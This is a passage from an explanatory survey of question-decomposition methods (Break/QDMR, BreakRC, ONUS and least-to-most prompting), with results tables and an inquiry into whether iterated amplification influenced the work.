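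Experts judged 97.4% of a random sample of 500 decompositions correct, including 3.6% that workers could have split further. These experts had also written the guidelines, so the figure shows how well workers followed the researchers' idea of a decomposition, not whether others would split the questions the same way. In one incorrect decomposition, the steps returned institutions that were either private or founded after 1990, although the question required both.

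### BreakRC: answering HotpotQA step by step

To test whether the decompositions help, Wolfson and colleagues used the harder version of HotpotQA, in which a system has to search Wikipedia. Their system, BreakRC, works through a high-level QDMR in order. It relies on a routine called Answer, which takes a question, retrieves ten paragraphs by matching words and pairs of words, and gives them to a single-hop BERT model from the DecompRC project. The model returns possible answers with probabilities. What BreakRC does with a step depends on the operator:

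- For a select step, it passes the step to Answer unchanged.
- For a project step, it replaces the reference with the earlier answer and passes the result to Answer.
- For a filter step, it turns the condition into a question and passes that to Answer. It then multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability from the earlier step and rescales the products so that they sum to 1. Intersection steps work similarly.
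- For a comparison, it compares the numbers from earlier steps directly, without using the reading model.

One example of a filter is the question of which actor from *Willow* also starred in *The Usual Suspects*. Suppose the step about *The Usual Suspects* gives Kevin Spacey 0.6 and Kevin Pollak 0.4, and the question about *Willow* gives them 0.1 and 0.5. The products are 0.06 and 0.20, which rescale to 0.23 and 0.77, so Pollak overtakes Spacey.

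The baseline, BERTQA, searches with the original question and retrieves as many paragraphs in total as BreakRC. Its reading model was trained on HotpotQA, while BreakRC's was trained only on SQuAD, a dataset of single-hop questions. Another system, Combined, uses BreakRC only to find paragraphs. BERTQA then reads the ten best of these together with the original question.

The table shows results on 2,765 development questions. The last column gives the percentage of questions for which the search found both paragraphs needed.

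| System | Source of decompositions | EM | F1 | Both found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTQA | none | 33.6 | 43.3 | 46.3 |
| BreakRC | crowd workers | 34.6 | 44.6 | 59.2 |
| BreakRC | trained model | 28.8 | 37.7 | 52.5 |
| Combined | crowd workers | 41.2 | 52.4 | 59.2 |
| Combined | trained model | 38.3 | 49.3 | 52.5 |
| Combined | grammatical rules | 32.7 | 42.6 | 40.3 |
| One search per noun phrase | none | 31.7 | 41.2 | 40.8 |

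Decomposition raised F1 by nine points when people wrote the steps and by six when a model did. The gain came from the content and order of the steps, not just from the extra searches that each decomposition leads to. Searching for each noun phrase in the question separately (last row) did worse than one search with the whole question, and splitting the question with 12 grammar-based rules didn't help either.

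Results by question type suggest why the order matters. On bridge questions, which made up 48% of the sample, human decompositions raised the share of questions for which both paragraphs were found from 31.6% to 59.8%. On comparison questions, which already name both things to look up, that share rose only from 75.8% to 78.0%.

### Why predicted decompositions hurt BreakRC

With decompositions from a trained model, BreakRC scored 37.7 F1, almost six points below BERTQA, even though it found the right paragraphs more often. The way BreakRC answers questions contributed to the low score. Even with human decompositions, it barely beat BERTQA, partly because it had no procedure for Boolean steps, which 9.4% of the questions need, and because its reading model had never trained on HotpotQA.

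BreakRC's score fell another seven points when it used predicted decompositions. These came from CopyNet, a model that generates steps word by word and can copy words from the question. The researchers checked 50 of its high-level decompositions by hand. Four matched the human version exactly, 23 were worded differently but meant the same, and 23 were wrong. One question was about a star of the television series *MASH* who made a cameo appearance in *Dayton's Devils*. CopyNet's first step referred to "the MASH" instead of the star. BreakRC inserts each answer into the next step, so one mistake can make every later step wrong. Combined is less sensitive to such mistakes because even a garbled step contains useful search words, and BERTQA still receives the original question.

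Models have since become better at writing decompositions. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) reports a manual check of 120 machine-written decompositions. Strong open models usually produced usable ones, and weaker models were less reliable.

### Do the steps help a model that already has the right text?

In the HotpotQA experiment, most of the benefit came from better searching. In *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (2023), Wei, Lawrie and colleagues removed the search and gave models the text they needed. They used Break's human-written decompositions for HotpotQA and for DROP, a dataset of questions about paragraphs that often require counting or arithmetic.

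They compared explicit and implicit uses of a decomposition. In the explicit method, a model answers each sub-question and inserts the answer into the next. In the implicit method, the model receives the original question with only the names of the decomposition's operators in front of it. For a question about who both co-founded a film company and produced films with Jason Lee, the input would be SELECT and INTERSECTION followed by the question.

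When the models were trained on all the available examples, neither method beat training on the plain questions. Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, reached 59.9 EM on HotpotQA with plain questions, 57.0 with the implicit method and 54.8 with the explicit one. The explicit method is at a disadvantage because the training signal reaches only the last step and cannot correct the earlier ones. When Alpaca was given all the steps and its earlier answers at once, its score rose to 58.7.

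Decomposition did help when training data was scarce. A model that answered sub-questions without any training on HotpotQA outperformed models trained on a small number of plain questions. One of those models needed between 100 and 250 examples to overtake it, and another needed between 250 and 1,000.

Wei and colleagues also examined 50 errors by the untrained explicit method. In 40% of them, a wrong sub-answer led to errors in later steps, and in 18% only the last step went wrong. The remaining 42% came from faults in the data, often because the dataset listed only one form of a name. For example, "Kevin Pollak" was marked wrong because the reference answer was "Kevin Elliot Pollak".

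### Break and QDMR in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the notation and the data. *SALA* adopts the 13 operators as its basic set. Ma, Jiang and Huang (2025), in *Problem-Solving Logic Guided Curriculum In-Context Learning for LLMs Complex Reasoning*, trained a model on Break to predict which operators a question needs, in order. For the prompt, they then chose worked examples whose operators matched the beginning of that sequence, and arranged them from fewest steps to most. Average accuracy across five datasets was 72.37%, compared with 70.13% for the best competing selection method. With the examples in random order, the same kind of selection reached 70.11%, so the advantage depended on the ordering.

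Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, use two-step decompositions from Break to detect unreliable answers. They ask a model a question directly, then have it answer the two steps in turn, and check whether the final answers agree. Across twelve language models, those whose two answers agreed more often were also more accurate, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.94 on four datasets. On HotpotQA and DROP, the two datasets for which the steps came from Break, the check only matched a common method that samples several chains of thought and tests whether they agree. It did better than that method on the other two datasets, which come with their own decompositions.

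Wolfson, Break's first author, has since used QDMR to build a much harder test, *MoNaCo* (Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025). Its 1,315 questions require evidence from 43 Wikipedia pages on average. Finding which Nobel Prize category has the fewest recipients born in Asia, for example, takes six steps and 871 pages. One person could not practically answer such questions, so experienced workers first wrote a QDMR for each, and ten workers answered the roughly 90,000 resulting sub-questions. A program inserted earlier answers into later steps and did the counting, sorting and comparing, for which the researchers extended QDMR to 31 operators. Of the 15 language models tested, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 61.2 F1.

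Of the work with QDMR, this procedure comes closest to amplification, since it produces reference answers that no worker would have written alone. It still differs from factored cognition, because workers saw the original question along with each sub-question, to resolve ambiguities, and did not split sub-questions further. The answers are used to test models, not to train a better helper for the next round. *MoNaCo* cites no work on amplification and nothing by Ought.

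### Where QDMR came from

Wolfson and colleagues write that the main inspiration for QDMR was SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and they also mention semantic parsing and SPARQL, another query language. QDMR's operators support this account, since union, intersection, grouping and sorting are standard database operations and "project" is a term from database theory. The senior author, Jonathan Berant, had also co-written the 2018 paper on splitting questions into web searches.

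Their stated motive came from the study of language. People can break a question into simpler ones before they know where to find the answer, and the researchers considered this ability central to human language. They expected models that understand questions better to do well on tasks with many steps or little training data. They did not mention supervising systems on tasks that people cannot check.

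The paper cites nothing by Christiano or Ought, and nothing on amplification or factored cognition. The acknowledgments list the Israel Science Foundation, the Yandex Initiative for Machine Learning and the European Research Council, but no funder of AI safety research. The dates allow for influence, but QDMR has none of amplification's more specific features. One person writes all the steps in advance, nobody splits a sub-question further, and BreakRC does not train on its own answers.

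The missing citations do not rule out an influence from alignment research, but the claim that the motive or the technique came from there is unsupported, and the paper gives other sources for both.

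## Unsupervised question decomposition: the case with a documented link to amplification

Break depended on decompositions that crowd workers wrote. Perez and colleagues trained a model to split questions without showing it any human-written decompositions. They called the method One-to-N Unsupervised Sequence transduction (ONUS) because it turns one hard question into several easier ones. Their paper cites the amplification paper, which the DecompRC and QDMR papers do not.

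ONUS only writes the sub-questions. A single-hop model answers them, and a recomposition model uses those answers to answer the original question. For the question "Are both Coldplay and Pierre Bouvier from the same country?", ONUS wrote "Where are Coldplay and Coldplay from?" and "What country is Pierre Bouvier from?" The first sub-question is clumsy, but the single-hop model still found a sentence describing Coldplay as a British band. For the second, it found a sentence describing Bouvier as a Canadian singer, and the recomposition model answered "no".

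### Mining questions from the web

Training a neural network to write text takes many examples. HotpotQA supplied about 90,000 multi-hop questions and SQuAD 2, the second version of the single-hop dataset, about 130,000 simple ones. Perez and colleagues looked for more in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They kept sentences that began with a common question word, such as "who" or "what", and ended with a question mark. They then trained a classifier on 60,000 questions to identify which of the kept sentences resembled SQuAD questions and which resembled HotpotQA questions.

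This gave them 10.1 million single-hop and 2.4 million multi-hop questions. The sorting relies on resemblance, so a question in the multi-hop collection does not necessarily need two facts. Drawing candidate sub-questions from the large collection instead of from SQuAD alone raised the whole system's F1 from 79.2 to 80.1.

### Retrieving a rough pair of sub-questions

The next step gives every HotpotQA question a rough decomposition made of existing questions. A good set of sub-questions should resemble the hard question but not repeat one another. If q is the hard question, S the collection of simple questions and f a measure of similarity, the program looks for the set of questions s₁, …, s_N in S with the highest value of

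Σᵢ f(q, sᵢ) − Σᵢ﹤ⱼ f(sᵢ, sⱼ)

The first sum rewards similarity to the hard question, and the second penalises redundancy. Perez and colleagues set N to 2, because HotpotQA questions usually take two hops, which leaves

score(s₁, s₂) = f(q, s₁) + f(q, s₂) − f(s₁, s₂)

To compute f, the program looks up a list of 300 numbers for each word in the two questions and adds up each question's lists, so word order doesn't affect the result. It then takes the cosine of the angle between the two totals, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

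The following similarities are invented. The hard question is again "Who was born earlier, George Washington or Abraham Lincoln?"

| Pair of candidates | Similarity to the hard question | Similarity to each other | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When was George Washington born?" and "What year was George Washington born?" | 0.80 + 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| "When was George Washington born?" and "When was Abraham Lincoln born?" | 0.80 + 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

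Without the penalty, the first pair would win by 1.60 to 1.55, and the system would ask for Washington's birthday twice.

Ten million questions form about 50 trillion pairs, too many to score. So the program finds the 1,000 questions most similar to the hard question and scores only the 499,500 pairs among those.

The retrieved questions are often about the wrong people or places. The program replaces each name that isn't in the hard question with a random name of the same type that is, if there is one. The pairs are still poor decompositions. One HotpotQA question asks who sang the lead single from the album *Confessions*, and mentions that another popular song was stuck behind that single for eight weeks. The program retrieved "Which single was released as the album's lead single?" and a vague question about who wrote the songs and what the stories behind them were.

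The scoring formula also penalises longer decompositions too heavily, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of sub-questions. If every candidate has a similarity of 0.8 to the hard question and 0.6 to the others, two candidates score 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, but three score only 2.4 − 1.8 = 0.6. Perez and colleagues found that the formula always preferred two. They tried an alternative that looks for sub-questions whose number lists add up to the list for the hard question. It could recover some artificial three-part questions, but in a version of the system with a weaker single-hop model, it scored 79.4 F1 on HotpotQA, against 79.9 for the original formula.

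### Learning to split without trusting the pairs

A model trained directly to produce each retrieved pair from its hard question also learns the mistakes in the pairs. In one test, the researchers paired hard questions with random simple ones and trained a model directly on the result. Given the question about *Confessions*, it produced a question about the maximum number of students allowed to take part in a programme.

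Perez and colleagues instead used a method from machine translation that trains a translator on separate collections of English and French text without matching their sentences. ONUS treats hard questions as one language and pairs of simple questions as the other. It uses the retrieved pairs as examples of what a decomposition looks like, but ignores which question each pair was retrieved for.

The researchers started with a network already trained to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia, and trained it further on the questions from the web. They then trained it on two tasks at the same time.

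The first is denoising. The program damages a question or a pair of sub-questions by hiding some words, deleting others and shuffling neighbouring ones, and the model must restore the original. If d is a pair of sub-questions and d̃ its damaged version, training increases log p(d | d̃), the log-probability the model assigns to the original text. It does the same for hard questions. This teaches the model to write fluently in both "languages", but not to translate between them.

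The second task, back-translation, connects the two:

1. The model reads a pair of sub-questions d from the collection and writes a hard question q̂ that might correspond to it.
2. Training increases log p(d | q̂), the log-probability of getting back to d from q̂.
3. The model reads a real hard question q and writes a pair of sub-questions d̂.
4. Training increases log p(q | d̂).

The model's own text is used only as input, and the target is always a question or pair from the collection. An awkward q̂ therefore makes the task harder but does not teach the model to write awkwardly. Step 2 trains the model to turn a hard question into simple ones, which ONUS needs to do later.

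The model could reconstruct a hard question perfectly by simply copying it instead of decomposing it. To guard against this, the researchers measured how closely questions reconstructed from their decompositions matched the originals, and multiplied this by the share of acceptable decompositions. An acceptable decomposition had exactly two sub-questions, neither of them longer than the original or containing all of its words. The researchers stopped training when this product had not improved for three passes through the data. This method required no human decompositions, and the resulting model was about as good as the best one from the same training run.

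For the question about *Confessions*, the finished model wrote "What is the name of the singer?" and a second sub-question that asked for the song and kept the rest of the original. These sub-questions are closer to the subject than the retrieved pair, but the second is still nearly as complicated as the original.

### Answering the sub-questions and recomposing

Perez and colleagues trained the single-hop model on SQuAD 2 and on the HotpotQA questions labelled as easy. They did not train it further on multi-hop questions or adapt it to the sub-questions that ONUS generates, but they randomly deleted 5% of the words in its training questions so that it could handle bad grammar.

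It reads each paragraph separately. For every possible answer s in a paragraph p it computes a score l(s), and for the paragraph as a whole a score n(p) for containing no answer. The probability of s is then

p(s) = e^(l(s) − n(p)) / Σ e^(l(s′) − n(p′))

where the sum runs over all possible answers in all paragraphs. Suppose only two answers are possible and both have l = 5, but n is 1 for the first paragraph and 4 for the second. The probabilities are e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹), or about 0.95, and 0.05. The model has found two equally plausible phrases and prefers the one from the paragraph that looks relevant.

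The model passes on the whole sentence that contains its answer. For the question "Who is older, Annie Morton or Terry Richardson?", the first sub-question was only "Who is Annie Morton?" The model answered "American model", which doesn't help compare their ages, but the sentence containing that answer also gave her date of birth.

The recomposition model receives the original question, the two sub-questions, the two answer sentences and the ten paragraphs. It has the same design as the single-hop model but trains on all of HotpotQA. If c stands for the paragraphs and a for the reference answer, training increases

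log p(a | c, q, [s₁, a₁], [s₂, a₂])

where a₁ and a₂ are the answer sentences. No rule tells the model how to combine them. DecompRC had to choose among fixed operations, such as picking the smaller number, whereas this model learns from reference answers what to do with the sentences, and it can ignore them.

### Results on three versions of HotpotQA

Perez and colleagues tested on the ordinary development questions and two harder versions, one with Jiang and Bansal's misleading paragraphs added and one with the new distractors from the DecompRC project. The table gives F1 scores. All rows after the first two use the same single-hop and recomposition models, so they differ only in where the sub-questions come from.

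| Source of the sub-questions | Original | Misleading paragraphs | New distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, single-hop model alone | 66.7 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| None, trained on all of HotpotQA | 77.0 | 65.2 | 67.1 |
| Random questions | 78.4 | 70.9 | 70.7 |
| Retrieved pairs, unchanged | 78.9 | 72.4 | 72.0 |
| Model trained directly on retrieved pairs | 78.9 | 73.1 | 73.0 |
| ONUS, starting from random pairs | 79.8 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
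| ONUS, starting from retrieved pairs | 80.1 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| DecompRC | 79.8 | 76.3 | 77.7 |

ONUS added 3.1 points on the original questions and 10 to 11 on the harder versions. The second row helps explain the difference. Training on multi-hop questions put the baseline ten points ahead of the single-hop model on the original questions, but less than two points ahead when the paragraphs changed, apparently because much of what it had learned was specific to the usual distractors.

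The retrieval step contributed surprisingly little, as ONUS lost at most 0.6 points when it started from random pairs instead. Almost all of the benefit of training came from denoising and back-translation, which need examples of simple questions but don't need them to be matched to complex ones.

Random questions also did better than no sub-questions. A likely reason is that the program replaced names in them too. An unrelated question about another musician could become a question about Pierre Bouvier, and the single-hop model might then return a useful sentence about him.

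ONUS and DecompRC were about equally useful, with ONUS slightly ahead on the original questions and DecompRC slightly ahead with new distractors. DecompRC had needed only 400 annotated questions, so ONUS did not save much annotation on this dataset. ONUS was more general, because one model handled all the question types for which DecompRC had separate procedures. Its sub-questions were also in better English. A classifier judged 60.9% of them well-formed, compared with 32.6% of DecompRC's.

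On the official test set, the system reached 66.33 EM and 79.34 F1. Two leading systems of the time, SAE and HGN, reached 79.62 and 82.19 F1. Unlike Perez and colleagues' system, both were trained on HotpotQA's labels for the sentences that contain the needed facts.

### The answers helped, but the sub-questions did not

To find out which part of a decomposition mattered, the researchers retrained the recomposition model with parts of its input missing. The scores are F1 on the original development questions.

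| Input added to the question and paragraphs | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 |
| Sub-questions only | 76.9 |
| Sub-questions with a random name as each answer | 76.9 |
| Sub-questions with short answers | 77.8 |
| Sub-questions with answer sentences | 80.1 |
| Answer sentences only | 80.2 |

The sub-questions did not help by themselves, and the recomposition model no longer needed them once the single-hop model had used them to find the right sentences. This suggests that the gain came from the retrieved evidence, and that showing the model how a question divides did not help it to reason. Consistent with this, accuracy was higher when the retrieved sentences were the ones that HotpotQA's annotators had marked as necessary.

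The baseline's design may have made this evidence more valuable. The baseline and the recomposition model both read each paragraph separately, so the baseline could never combine facts from two paragraphs. Attaching the answer sentences to the question let the recomposition model see a sentence from one paragraph while reading another. A baseline that read all the paragraphs together might have gained less from the added sentences. Wei and colleagues' later experiments, which gave models the necessary text from the start, are consistent with this.

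The system didn't depend on the best possible decomposition. When the researchers used the model's fifth choice instead of its first, F1 fell only to 79.3. Using a single-hop model that scored ten points lower when it answered HotpotQA questions directly reduced the final result by just 0.2 points. But a wrong sub-answer could still decide the outcome. In the question about Annie Morton, the single-hop model found a sentence about an English footballer called Terry Richardson, born in 1999. The final answer, that Morton is older, follows from that sentence whether or not he was the Richardson the question meant.

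F1 rose most on comparison questions, from 73.8 to 80.1, and only from 80.1 to 81.7 on bridge questions. ONUS generates both sub-questions before either is answered, which suits comparisons, but it cannot put the first answer into the second half of a bridge question.

Stronger recomposition models gained more from decomposition. The gain was 1.2 points for small BERT, 2.6 for large BERT and 3.1 for RoBERTa, an improved model about the same size as large BERT. This matters for amplification because a method for extending what models can do would be of little use if better models stopped benefiting from it. However, three models on one dataset are weak evidence for a trend, and all three are tiny by present standards.

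ONUS also mostly copies words from the original question. This is enough for HotpotQA, but Perez and colleagues note that not all complex questions can be split this way. They tried the model, without further training, on CLEVR, a dataset of questions about pictures of simple objects. One question asked what material a ball was and identified the ball by its position relative to three other objects. The first sub-question was "What material is the small ball?", which leaves out the information needed to find the right ball.

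### What Perez said about amplification

The first author, Ethan Perez, described his motives in a podcast episode, Towards Data Science's *Making AI Safe through Debate*. A catalogue entry, Towards Data Science's *74. Ethan Perez* (2021), dates the episode to 10 March 2021, about a year after the first preprint.

Perez said that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made him think about the long-term effects of AI and led him to a research internship at Mila. Afterwards he looked for methods that could take AI beyond human ability and saw few plausible ones. His search led him to iterated distillation and amplification, and to debate, in which AI systems argue for different answers before a human judge.

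His reasoning was close to that of the amplification paper, but his example came from philosophy. Nobody has a set of correct answers for training a model on whether people have free will. But a system might split the question into what free will means and what neuroscience has found about it, and keep splitting until an existing model can answer the parts.

The interviewer, Jeremie Harris, asked what such systems could currently do. Perez replied that "this is like the amplification in iterated amplification" and gave his own work as the example. He described one model that writes sub-questions, a second that answers them and a third that combines the answers, with the birthdays of Washington and Lincoln as an illustration. He had used this setup in two projects, ONUS and a later one in which GPT-3 wrote the sub-questions, so his description covers ONUS, although he did not single it out.

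The interview is imperfect evidence. Perez gave it after the paper had come out, in a series about AI safety, and Harris had introduced him as an expert on systems of this kind. Someone in that position might describe a more direct path from amplification to his own work than he would have at the start. Perez also cared more about extending human knowledge than about keeping control of AI systems, and Harris remarked on the difference. This preference shows which part of the idea attracted him, but it does not count against influence, since amplification's inventors also began with tasks beyond human scale.

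Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, supported Perez with a fellowship. Its profile of him gives the same motive as the podcast, without prompting from Harris. According to the profile, he wanted algorithms that could eventually answer questions people cannot, and supervised learning "cannot answer such questions, even in principle".

### The citation appeared in a later version

In the introduction to the final version of their paper, dated 6 October 2020, Perez and colleagues cite the amplification paper for the idea of using easy questions to answer hard ones. An earlier version from the same year includes the idea in the same place without a citation, and the amplification paper is not in its reference list. But the earlier version's acknowledgments do thank Paul Christiano for feedback, and his name is the first of ten.

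The earlier reference list shows no link to alignment research, although Perez and colleagues were already in touch with Christiano, who proposed amplification. The acknowledgement is also limited evidence, because Christiano may have commented on a nearly finished draft, and his comments may have prompted the citation. In the same sentence, Perez and colleagues also thank Jonathan Berant, who co-authored QDMR; Sewon Min, who co-authored DecompRC; and Alexis Conneau, who had helped develop the translation method that ONUS uses.

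In the earlier version, Perez acknowledges only a fellowship from the US National Science Foundation, while in the final version he also acknowledges a fellowship from Open Philanthropy. The main results were already in the earlier version, so Open Philanthropy's money is unlikely to have started the project.

The interview, the fellowship profile, the thanks and the citation are good evidence that amplification influenced Perez's motive. They are weaker evidence about his four co-authors. Perez and colleagues' abstract, which Wen-tau Yih reproduces on his website, gives a more ordinary reason for the method: writing decompositions by hand is cumbersome, and an unsupervised method can learn from millions of questions on the internet. It does not mention amplification or AI safety. This is compatible with Perez's account, because he could have had a long-term reason for splitting questions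 and a practical reason for doing it without labels.

Alignment researchers also saw a connection. Ought's primer on factored cognition lists the paper next to the amplification paper in the references for its chapter on *recursive amplification*. This is evidence of how they received the work, but not of where it came from.

### The technique came from machine translation

On the Towards Data Science podcast, Perez also said that his team had used "crazy methods" from unsupervised machine translation to generate sub-questions without supervision. This matches the paper, which adapts denoising, back-translation, the rule for when to stop training, and the idea of mining the web for training text from translation research.

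Two members of the team had already worked on such methods. Kyunghyun Cho had helped to write an early paper on translation without matched sentences, and Patrick Lewis had led a project on training question-answering systems without labelled questions. Perez and colleagues cite both. They trace earlier work on decomposition through Watson, DecompRC, LUNAR and neural module networks.

ONUS lacks the more specific features of amplification. It splits a question into two parts and doesn't split those parts further. The human in the 2018 amplification scheme reads each sub-answer before writing the next sub-question, while ONUS generates both sub-questions at once. The single-hop model works in isolation, but so does any off-the-shelf model of its kind. The recomposition model receives everything, including the original question.

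Perez and colleagues did not use distillation either. In distillation, a model learns new answers from a slower, more capable version of itself. Back-translation also trains the model on text it has written, but the model learns to recover questions that already exist.

The two methods also need opposite kinds of help from people. In amplification, people show how to split questions but don't have to supply the final answers. ONUS learns to split questions without examples, but its recomposition model learns from about 90,000 reference answers, so "unsupervised" applies only to the first stage. Because it needs those answers, ONUS as it stands could not be trained on questions like the one about free will that Perez used to explain his interest in amplification. To get closer to amplification, his team would have needed to train the single-hop model on the system's answers to unlabelled hard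 questions, then repeat the process with the improved model.

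## Least-to-most prompting: solving problems harder than the examples

ONUS learned to split questions by training on millions of examples from the web. By 2022, large language models could learn a new task from a few-shot prompt, which gives a few worked examples before the new problem. Researchers could therefore teach a model to split problems by writing a few example splits themselves. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues at Google did this in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022).

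Least-to-most prompting was meant to fix a weakness of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the worked examples include the reasoning steps that lead to each answer. Chain-of-thought prompting worked well when the new problem was about as hard as the examples, but poorly when it was harder. Solving problems harder than the examples is called easy-to-hard generalisation. In the simplest case, length generalisation, the new problems are longer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) distinguishes problems with more text from problems that need more steps. In its mathematical model, a system trained on chains of one fixed length makes the fewest errors at that length, and more errors the more a problem differs from that length.

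### One prompt for splitting and one for solving

Least-to-most prompting has two stages. In the first, the prompt gives fixed examples of problems split into sub-problems, followed by the new problem, and the model lists the new problem's sub-problems. The model solves them in the second stage, after the whole list is written. In self-ask, a later method, the model instead writes each sub-question after seeing the answer to the previous one.

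In the second stage, the model solves the sub-problems in order, with a new prompt for each one. This prompt has three parts:

1. fixed examples of solved sub-problems
2. the sub-problems already solved, with the model's answers
3. the next sub-problem

The last sub-problem is the original problem, so there is no separate recomposition step. In one example, Amy needs four minutes to climb a water slide and one minute to slide down, and the slide closes in 15 minutes. To find out how many times she can slide before it closes, the model first works out that each trip takes five minutes. It then answers the original question with that result in its prompt and gets three. For some tasks, a single prompt can cover both decomposing the problem and solving the sub-problems.

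### Joining the last letters of a list of words

In the simplest test, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a list. Zhou, the paper's first author, says in the slides for a 2023 talk, *Teach Language Models to Reason*, that the team created this task because it is trivial for people, but ordinary machine learning and few-shot prompts without reasoning steps fail at it.

The table gives the content of each prompt.

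| Prompt | List in the example | Content of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | think, machine, learning | "think"; "think, machine"; "think, machine, learning" |
| Solving, example 1 | think, machine | last letters "k" and "e", joined as "ke" |
| Solving, example 2 | think, machine, learning | earlier result "ke" and last letter "g", joined as "keg" |
| Chain of thought, example 1 | think, machine | last letters "k" and "e", joined as "ke" |
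| Chain of thought, example 2 | think, machine, learning | last letters "k", "e" and "g", joined as "keg" |

The least-to-most solving prompt differs from the chain-of-thought prompt only in its second example. The first example is a base case, which the model can solve without earlier results. The second is a recursive step, which Zhou calls "the trick from n to n+1". It uses the answer for a list to get the answer for a list one word longer.

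With the four-word list "gratified, contract, fortitude, blew", the two methods should proceed as follows:

| Step | Least-to-most | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "gratified" gives "d" | "gratified" ends in "d" |
| 2 | "d" and "t" make "dt" | "contract" ends in "t" |
| 3 | "dt" and "e" make "dte" | "fortitude" ends in "e" |
| 4 | "dte" and "w" make "dtew" | "blew" ends in "w" |
| 5 | | "d", "t", "e" and "w" make "dtew" |

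In the last step of the chain of thought, the model has to join four letters at once, although its examples join only two or three. With least-to-most prompting, it adds only one letter to a string at a time. Least-to-most prompting takes five calls to the model, one to split the problem and four to solve the sub-problems, while chain of thought takes one.

Zhou and colleagues tested code-davinci-002 on 500 lists of each length. The model, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, was a version of GPT-3 trained on computer code.

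| Words in the list | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 6 | 69.2% | 88.4% |
| 8 | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| 10 | 39.8% | 76.4% |
| 12 | 31.8% | 74.0% |

A list of n words needs n − 1 joins, so if every join succeeds with the same probability p, the accuracy for the whole list is pⁿ⁻¹. By this rough calculation, p is between 97% and 98% at every length with least-to-most prompting, so accuracy falls mainly because longer lists offer more chances for a mistake. With chain of thought, p falls from about 94% for four words to 90% for twelve, so each join also becomes less reliable.

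With least-to-most prompting, the model made most of its remaining errors when joining letters. For the list above, it dropped the "w" and answered "dte". It seldom got a last letter wrong, and it always split the lists correctly.

### SCAN: turning commands into actions

SCAN is a dataset of about 20,000 simple commands that Lake and Baroni published to test whether neural networks can recombine familiar parts in new ways. A system has to translate each command into a sequence of actions, so "look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. In the length split, the training commands need at most 22 actions and the test commands need 24 to 48. "Jump around right thrice and run around left thrice" has only nine words but needs 48 actions, because "around" means turning and acting four times.

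Zhou and colleagues wrote eight examples of how to split a command. In one of them, "jump opposite right thrice and walk" becomes "jump opposite right", "jump opposite right thrice" and "walk". Another 14 examples showed how to translate commands, using the notation of the programming language Python for repetition. The three parts of this command translate as follows:

| Sub-problem | Translation |
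|---|---|
| jump opposite right | `"TURN RIGHT" * 2 + "JUMP"` |
| jump opposite right thrice | `("TURN RIGHT" * 2 + "JUMP") * 3` |
| walk | `"WALK"` |

Joining the last two translations gives the answer, which a short program can expand into ten actions. The following table gives accuracy on the length split for three versions of GPT-3. The figures for text-davinci-002 come from a sample of 100 commands.

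| Model | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 16.2% | 99.7% |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.0% | 76.0% |
| code-davinci-001 | 0.0% | 60.7% |

The best model made only 13 mistakes on the whole test set. In six, it misapplied "twice" or "thrice" after "around", and in the other seven it treated "after" as "and".

Zhou and colleagues compared their 14 examples with the more than 15,000 that specialised SCAN systems train on. This comparison overstates the prompt's advantage, because the specialised systems have to work out the rules from commands and action sequences, while the prompt explains them. SCAN has a vocabulary of only 13 words, so 14 examples with every step written out can cover nearly the whole language. People also chose the order in which to build up a command, and the Python notation means the model doesn't have to write out long sequences.

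However, the chain-of-thought prompt contained the same 14 translation examples, including the Python notation, and lacked only the splitting stage. The information about SCAN in the examples therefore doesn't explain the gap between the two methods. Without the splitting stage, the examples were not enough for code-davinci-002 to apply the rules to long commands. The experiment shows that a model can reliably carry out a good decomposition procedure, but not that it can devise one.

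SCAN is still difficult for some systems. In *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), a special-purpose system trained on randomly generated grammars reached 99.59% on the full task. Ordinary transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, failed to generalise to longer sequences when trained directly on SCAN. Adding the system's library of rules to a transformer's input only slightly improved its results on the length split.

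### Why the gains were smaller on arithmetic problems

Zhou and colleagues also tested code-davinci-002 on GSM8K, a dataset of primary-school arithmetic problems, and on the numerical questions in DROP. They reported separate results for DROP's questions about American football.

| Test | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, all problems | 60.87% | 62.39% |
| GSM8K, problems with at least five steps | 39.07% | 45.23% |
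| DROP, football | 59.56% | 73.42% |
| DROP, other subjects | 74.77% | 82.45% |

On GSM8K, least-to-most prompting gained only 1.5 points overall, and most of that came from the longest problems. In an example from Zhou's slides, Eliza earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours of the week and 1.2 times as much for overtime. To find her pay for 45 hours, the model asks what she earns in the first 40 hours ($400), in overtime ($60) and in total ($460). The arithmetic is easy once the problem is split, but the model has to work out which amounts it needs because the problem doesn't list these three questions.

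A list of words, by contrast, always splits the same way, and a SCAN command splits according to a few rules. Zhou and colleagues gave this as the reason for their high scores on those tasks. They also suggested that DROP questions were mostly easy to split, which would explain why the gains were larger on DROP than on GSM8K.

Zhou and colleagues found that code-davinci-002 could solve nearly all GSM8K problems when given a correct decomposition, which means the model's main difficulty was finding one. But as they acknowledged, a correct decomposition of an arithmetic problem already contains much of the solution, so this result doesn't show that the model could have solved these problems by itself.

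A splitting prompt for one kind of problem may also fail on another. The arithmetic prompt did not teach the model to split questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" For these, Zhou used a new example about whether sunlight can reach the deepest part of the Black Sea. The example splits this into how deep the sea is and how far light penetrates, then compares the two.

### Do models trained to reason still need the prompt?

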